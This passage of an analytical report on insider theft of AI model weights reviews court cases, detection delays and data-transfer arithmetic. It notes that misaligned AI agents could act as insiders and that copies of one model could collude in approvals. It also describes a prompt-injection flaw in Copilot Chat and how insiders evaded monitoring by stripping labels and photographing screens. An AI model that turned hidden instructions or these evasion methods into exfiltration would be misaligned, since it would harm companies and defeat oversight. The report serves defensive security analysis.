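An outsider might also turn an agent against the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a flaw that researchers demonstrated in 2025 in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat. Attackers could use hidden instructions to extract access keys and source code from private projects. This material was tiny compared with a weight file, but a key can open a much larger store. The nearest entry on RAND's 2024 list is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker manipulates a model that can run code. It scores 2 even for amateurs and 4 from OC3 upwards.

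No prosecution could test an AI agent's own intent, because the trade-secret offences apply to people and organisations. A prosecutor could charge someone who told an agent to steal, but if nobody did, there might be no defendant. Company and government policies have a similar gap. Pistillo and colleagues found that most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to personnel. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has begun to address this gap. In September it updated its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020, adding AI manipulation and machine identities, which are accounts that belong to software, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

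Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if an agent gets past both. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a distinct insider threat. Their draft contains no measures specific to such models because, they argue, defences against states overlap substantially with those needed against misaligned models. That is reasonable for limits on outgoing data, but not for interviews and reference checks. Two-party authorisation would also need rethinking, because two copies of a model could share the same flaw, so one copy's approval of the other's request would add little protection.

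## How were the insiders caught, and what does the record miss?

Linwei Ding had been copying Google's documents for 19 months when the company found out through an investor pitch in Beijing. Software flagged some of the other insiders, in one case only after two years. All of these insiders were noticed, reported, and charged or sued, so their cases can't show how often insiders get away with copying.

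### Google's two chances to catch Ding

On 2 December 2023, Ding uploaded files to a second personal account. Google noticed, and an investigator questioned him six days after the upload. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's superseding indictment, Ding said he wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. That day he signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy. His first account still held more than 1,000 Google files when the FBI searched it the following January.

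Google already had logs that contradicted the statement. But the indictment describes no search of Ding's older activity until 29 December, when the company learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of Zhisuan. Google then found uploads going back to 21 May 2022, 587 days earlier. During the three weeks between the statement and the search, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

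Camera footage showed that Ding had also deceived Google about where he was. Google compares where employees scan their badges with where they log in, and a mismatch alerts its security team. On 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office. Prosecutors said the colleague was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government. It is unclear from the indictment whether the scans set off the alert, but investigators did not watch the footage until about 29 December. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

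The indictment also doesn't explain why Google noticed the December upload but not the earlier ones. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) gives part of the answer. A Google security manager testified that Ding's cutting and pasting had removed information identifying the material as Google's. Trying to show that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, Ding's lawyers argued that its confidentiality labels were unreliable and that some of the documents had none. The jury still convicted him, but any detection software that relies on labels will miss a document without one.

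### What an alert did in the Ghandali case

In August 2023, Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's uploads, which prosecutors say began about two years earlier. Google revoked her access, and she signed an affidavit that she had not shared its confidential information with anyone outside the company. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that the affidavit was false and that she and her husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, then looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone company kept them "to print out for court".

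The couple allegedly began photographing screens the same month. If the charges are true, the alert stopped one method of copying and the couple switched to another that Google's software could not detect. Many of the photographs showed Khosravi's work computer. As far as the charges describe it, Google's investigation did not involve Khosravi's employer. In their announcement, prosecutors give no date on which that employer noticed anything.

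An insider who wanted weights could not switch to photography, because photographing a 1 TB file would take decades. Closing the network and the ports therefore leaves a weight thief far fewer alternatives than it leaves someone stealing chip designs.

In both cases Google obtained a signed statement, which may help a company in court but does not show that the copies are gone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trade secrets top list of IP stolen* reported that a large percentage of insiders who stole intellectual property (IP) had already signed IP agreements.

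### What gave the others away?

Hongjin Tan drew attention to his copying by returning a thumb drive to Phillips 66 on the day he resigned. OpenAI found the recorder that Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly hid behind a television. The CIA learned of Joshua Schulte's theft when WikiLeaks announced it. The agency's task force admitted that the CIA might never have known if he had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

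| Case | What gave it away | Time since the copying began | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, first account | News of his pitch in Beijing | 19 months | Indictment; a jury later convicted him of theft |
| Ding, second account | Google noticed the upload | Six days at most | Indictment |
| Samaneh Ghandali, uploads | Google's security systems | About two years | Indictment |
| Ghandali and Khosravi, photographs | Not stated; the FBI found them in a search | Between six and seven months | Indictment |
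| Tan | He returned a thumb drive | Less than a month | Criminal complaint; he later pleaded guilty |
| Schulte | WikiLeaks published the files | Almost 11 months | CIA report; a jury later convicted him |
| Alfozan | OpenAI found the recorder | Several days for that device | Criminal complaint |

People also raised the alarm in cases not in the table. A colleague reported Jizhong Chen at Apple, and Xiaolang Zhang told his manager he was leaving for a competitor and later admitted copying files.

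Data-loss prevention software has a mixed record in these cases. By Intel's account, its controls stopped Jinfeng Luo's first transfer but not his second. Google detected Soroor Ghandali's USB copying in June 2022, yet her sister's alleged uploads continued for another year. The logs helped most afterwards, when investigators could use them to list what had been copied and when.

Researchers at CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University, had found roughly the same thing in older cases. In *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*, Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011) cautioned that many of the warning signs they identified would have revealed a theft only once it was under way or complete.

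### Would a company notice a terabyte leaving?

A terabyte transfer is much easier to spot than a PDF, provided that somebody measures the volume of outgoing data and investigates anything unusual. But spotting it helps only if the company can stop it in time:

amount lost = transfer rate × time until someone stops the transfer

The next table applies this to a 1 TB file, using the speeds and daily cap from the earlier examples. The last two rows use the times Google took with Ding's two accounts.

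| Time until someone stops it | Upload at 100 Mbit/s | Drive at 100 MB/s | Upload under a cap of 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 45 GB | 360 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 1 day | All of it | All of it | 10 GB |
| 6 days | All of it | All of it | 60 GB |
| 587 days | All of it | All of it | All of it |

Six days was a fairly quick response to 66 documents, but an uncapped upload could have sent out about 6.5 TB in that time. To keep half of a 1 TB file from getting out, a company would have to stop the upload within 11 hours, or stop copying to the drive within an hour and a half. This probably requires software that halts the transfer automatically, because nobody may read a Friday evening alert until Monday.

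With a cap of 10 GB a day and a six-day response, the thief would have at most 60 GB, or 6 percent of the file. The same cap would not have protected the file with a delay of 587 days, because the thief could have taken 5.9 TB by then.

Once a complete copy is outside, an alert can help the company identify the thief but can't bring the information back under its control. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected and reported the theft, but "the material is still gone". Google was still fairly lucky, because Ding had kept the documents in an account that American investigators could search, he was in California when they came, and prosecutors had no evidence that he had passed the secrets on. A drive of weights in another country would be much harder to trace.

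Someone who steals weights may also be less likely to give himself away as Ding did. To use his documents, Ding needed a company, staff and investors, and he had to promote himself to get them. Word of this reached Google. Someone with stolen weights needs far less help and could run the model for months without telling anybody. A thief who sold access or posted the file would be more visible. The public learned of the LLaMA and Miqu leaks because the files were posted. RAND cites these two cases when it counts at least one, and arguably two, leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

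### What do larger samples of insider cases show?

Hanley and colleagues took their cases from CERT's database of more than 550 insider crimes, which draws on sources ranging from investigators' notes to news reports. The database contained 64 thefts of intellectual property when they took their sample. They chose 50 that would probably have left traces monitoring software could detect, and recorded how the information got out.

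| Method | Cases out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Email from a work account | 15 |
| Removable media, such as discs and thumb drives | 15 |
| Remote access to the employer's network | 14 |
| Laptop taken off the premises | 10 |
| Physical removal, such as printed documents | 4 |
| Other network transfers made from work | 3 |

The numbers add up to more than 50 because some insiders used several methods. Nearly half of those who used email also used another method, so an employer who finds one suspicious email should check drives and laptops too.

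Insiders used non-network routes much more often for source code and finished software than for business plans. The researchers suggested that file size was part of the reason, because a plan fits in an email and a large software project may not. If size still has that effect, a weight thief would be more likely to use a drive than an upload. This is weak evidence about 2026, because home connections can now send much larger files than they could in 2011.

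The study is also too old to be of much use on cloud accounts. Uploads like Ding's would belong in the table's smallest category, which has only three cases. One of them, in which a programmer at an investment bank sent source code to an outside server, closely resembles Sergey Aleynikov's case. Habits had already changed within the sample, as insiders who used removable media mostly chose CDs before 2005 and thumb drives or external hard drives afterwards.

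With 50 cases, the difference between 15 and 14 is meaningless. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of 30 percent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and this sample was not random. The researchers selected cases with technical traces, which made photographs and paper look rarer than they probably were, and their list of methods has no entry for cameras.

They also cite an earlier CERT finding that most insiders who steal intellectual property do so within 30 days of leaving. In a book chapter published by InformIT, CERT recommends watching departing employees more closely. This would have helped with Tan and perhaps Luo. In Ding's case it would have covered the upload of 2 December, 24 days before he resigned, but none of the uploads to his first account. The 30-day pattern may partly be a product of detection, because employers tend to look hardest at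 people who have just resigned.

### How does a theft get into the record?

A theft becomes a criminal case only if the employer notices it and tells the authorities, and prosecutors then decide to bring charges. In a survey published in 2010 and cited by Hanley and colleagues, organisations said they had handled 72 percent of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* lists suggested reasons for not reporting incidents, including too little damage, too little evidence and fear of bad publicity. The theft of a frontier model would cause more than minor damage, but an AI company that relies on investors and government customers might fear bad publicity more than most organisations do.

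These filters can distort the picture badly. Suppose there are 100 careless thieves and 100 careful ones, and that employers notice half of the careless thefts but only 5 percent of the careful ones. Suppose also that employers take 28 percent of the thefts they notice outside the company, as the survey suggests, and that prosecutors charge half of those people. Then

careless thieves charged = 100 × 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7

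careful thieves charged = 100 × 0.05 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.7

About ten in every eleven defendants would be careless, even though careless people committed only half of the thefts. This result depends mainly on the assumption that careful thieves are ten times harder to notice. All of these rates except the 28 percent are invented, and the survey covered insider incidents of every kind.

Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, made the same objection to a study in which most of the insider attackers had been caught. The researchers had looked only at attacks that somebody noticed. He added that data theft is much harder to notice than disruption to a network, since the owner still has the data.

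Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would "systematically underestimate" what advanced attackers can do. Outsiders can't check the experts' claims, but the CIA's admission about Schulte is a documented example of the same problem.

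Ding's theft went unnoticed for 19 months, even though his judge called it "feeble", according to Law360. An insider with an intelligence service's help could plausibly go undetected for longer. The judge's word gives this only limited support, because it comes from a ruling on whether Ding meant to help the Chinese government, and even a disorganised thief can choose a method that the employer's software happens to miss.

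Prosecutors' priorities also shape the record. In April 2025 the same judge said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, the American cases over-represent insiders with links to China and under-represent people who take secrets to a domestic competitor. Economic espionage prosecutions are also "heavily vetted" at every stage, according to the lawyer David Ryan in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ’s Midtrial Dismissal* (2026). The vetting should remove many weak cases, though the Justice Department dismissed the one he was discussing, against China's Pangang Group, during the trial.

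### Is the lack of a known weight theft reassuring?

Theft of trade secrets has been a federal crime since 1996, but none of the cases described so far involves a file close to a terabyte. Portable drives of that size have been cheap for well over a decade, and some companies, such as oil surveyors, had terabytes of valuable data long before large language models existed. If taking such files were easy and worthwhile, somebody would probably have been caught doing it. The lack of such cases is therefore some evidence that large thefts are difficult, or at least that few insiders attempt them.

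For weights, however, the relevant period is short. Weight files seem to have reached terabytes only around 2023, and only a few companies have had any that large. Suppose, generously, that six companies have each held such weights for four years, which makes 24 company-years. If nobody has stolen any, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit on the yearly risk, with 95 percent confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ company-years = 3 ÷ 24 = 12.5 percent

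So even a record with no known thefts is consistent with a yearly chance of theft as high as one in eight at each company. This also assumes that every theft would have become public. If only half would have, the limit doubles to 25 percent. If only 7 percent would have, which is the share of careless thieves charged in the earlier example, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the record sets no upper limit on the chance of theft.

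The lack of known weight thefts could be due to few attempts or to strong defences. Many of the insiders in the court cases wanted material for a new job or business, and documents served that purpose well. As models become more valuable, more people may decide that the weights are worth the risk, and the past record would be of little use in predicting that. Even if the risk of theft stayed the same and every theft became public, six companies would need to go ten years without one to bring the upper limit on that risk down to 5 percent.
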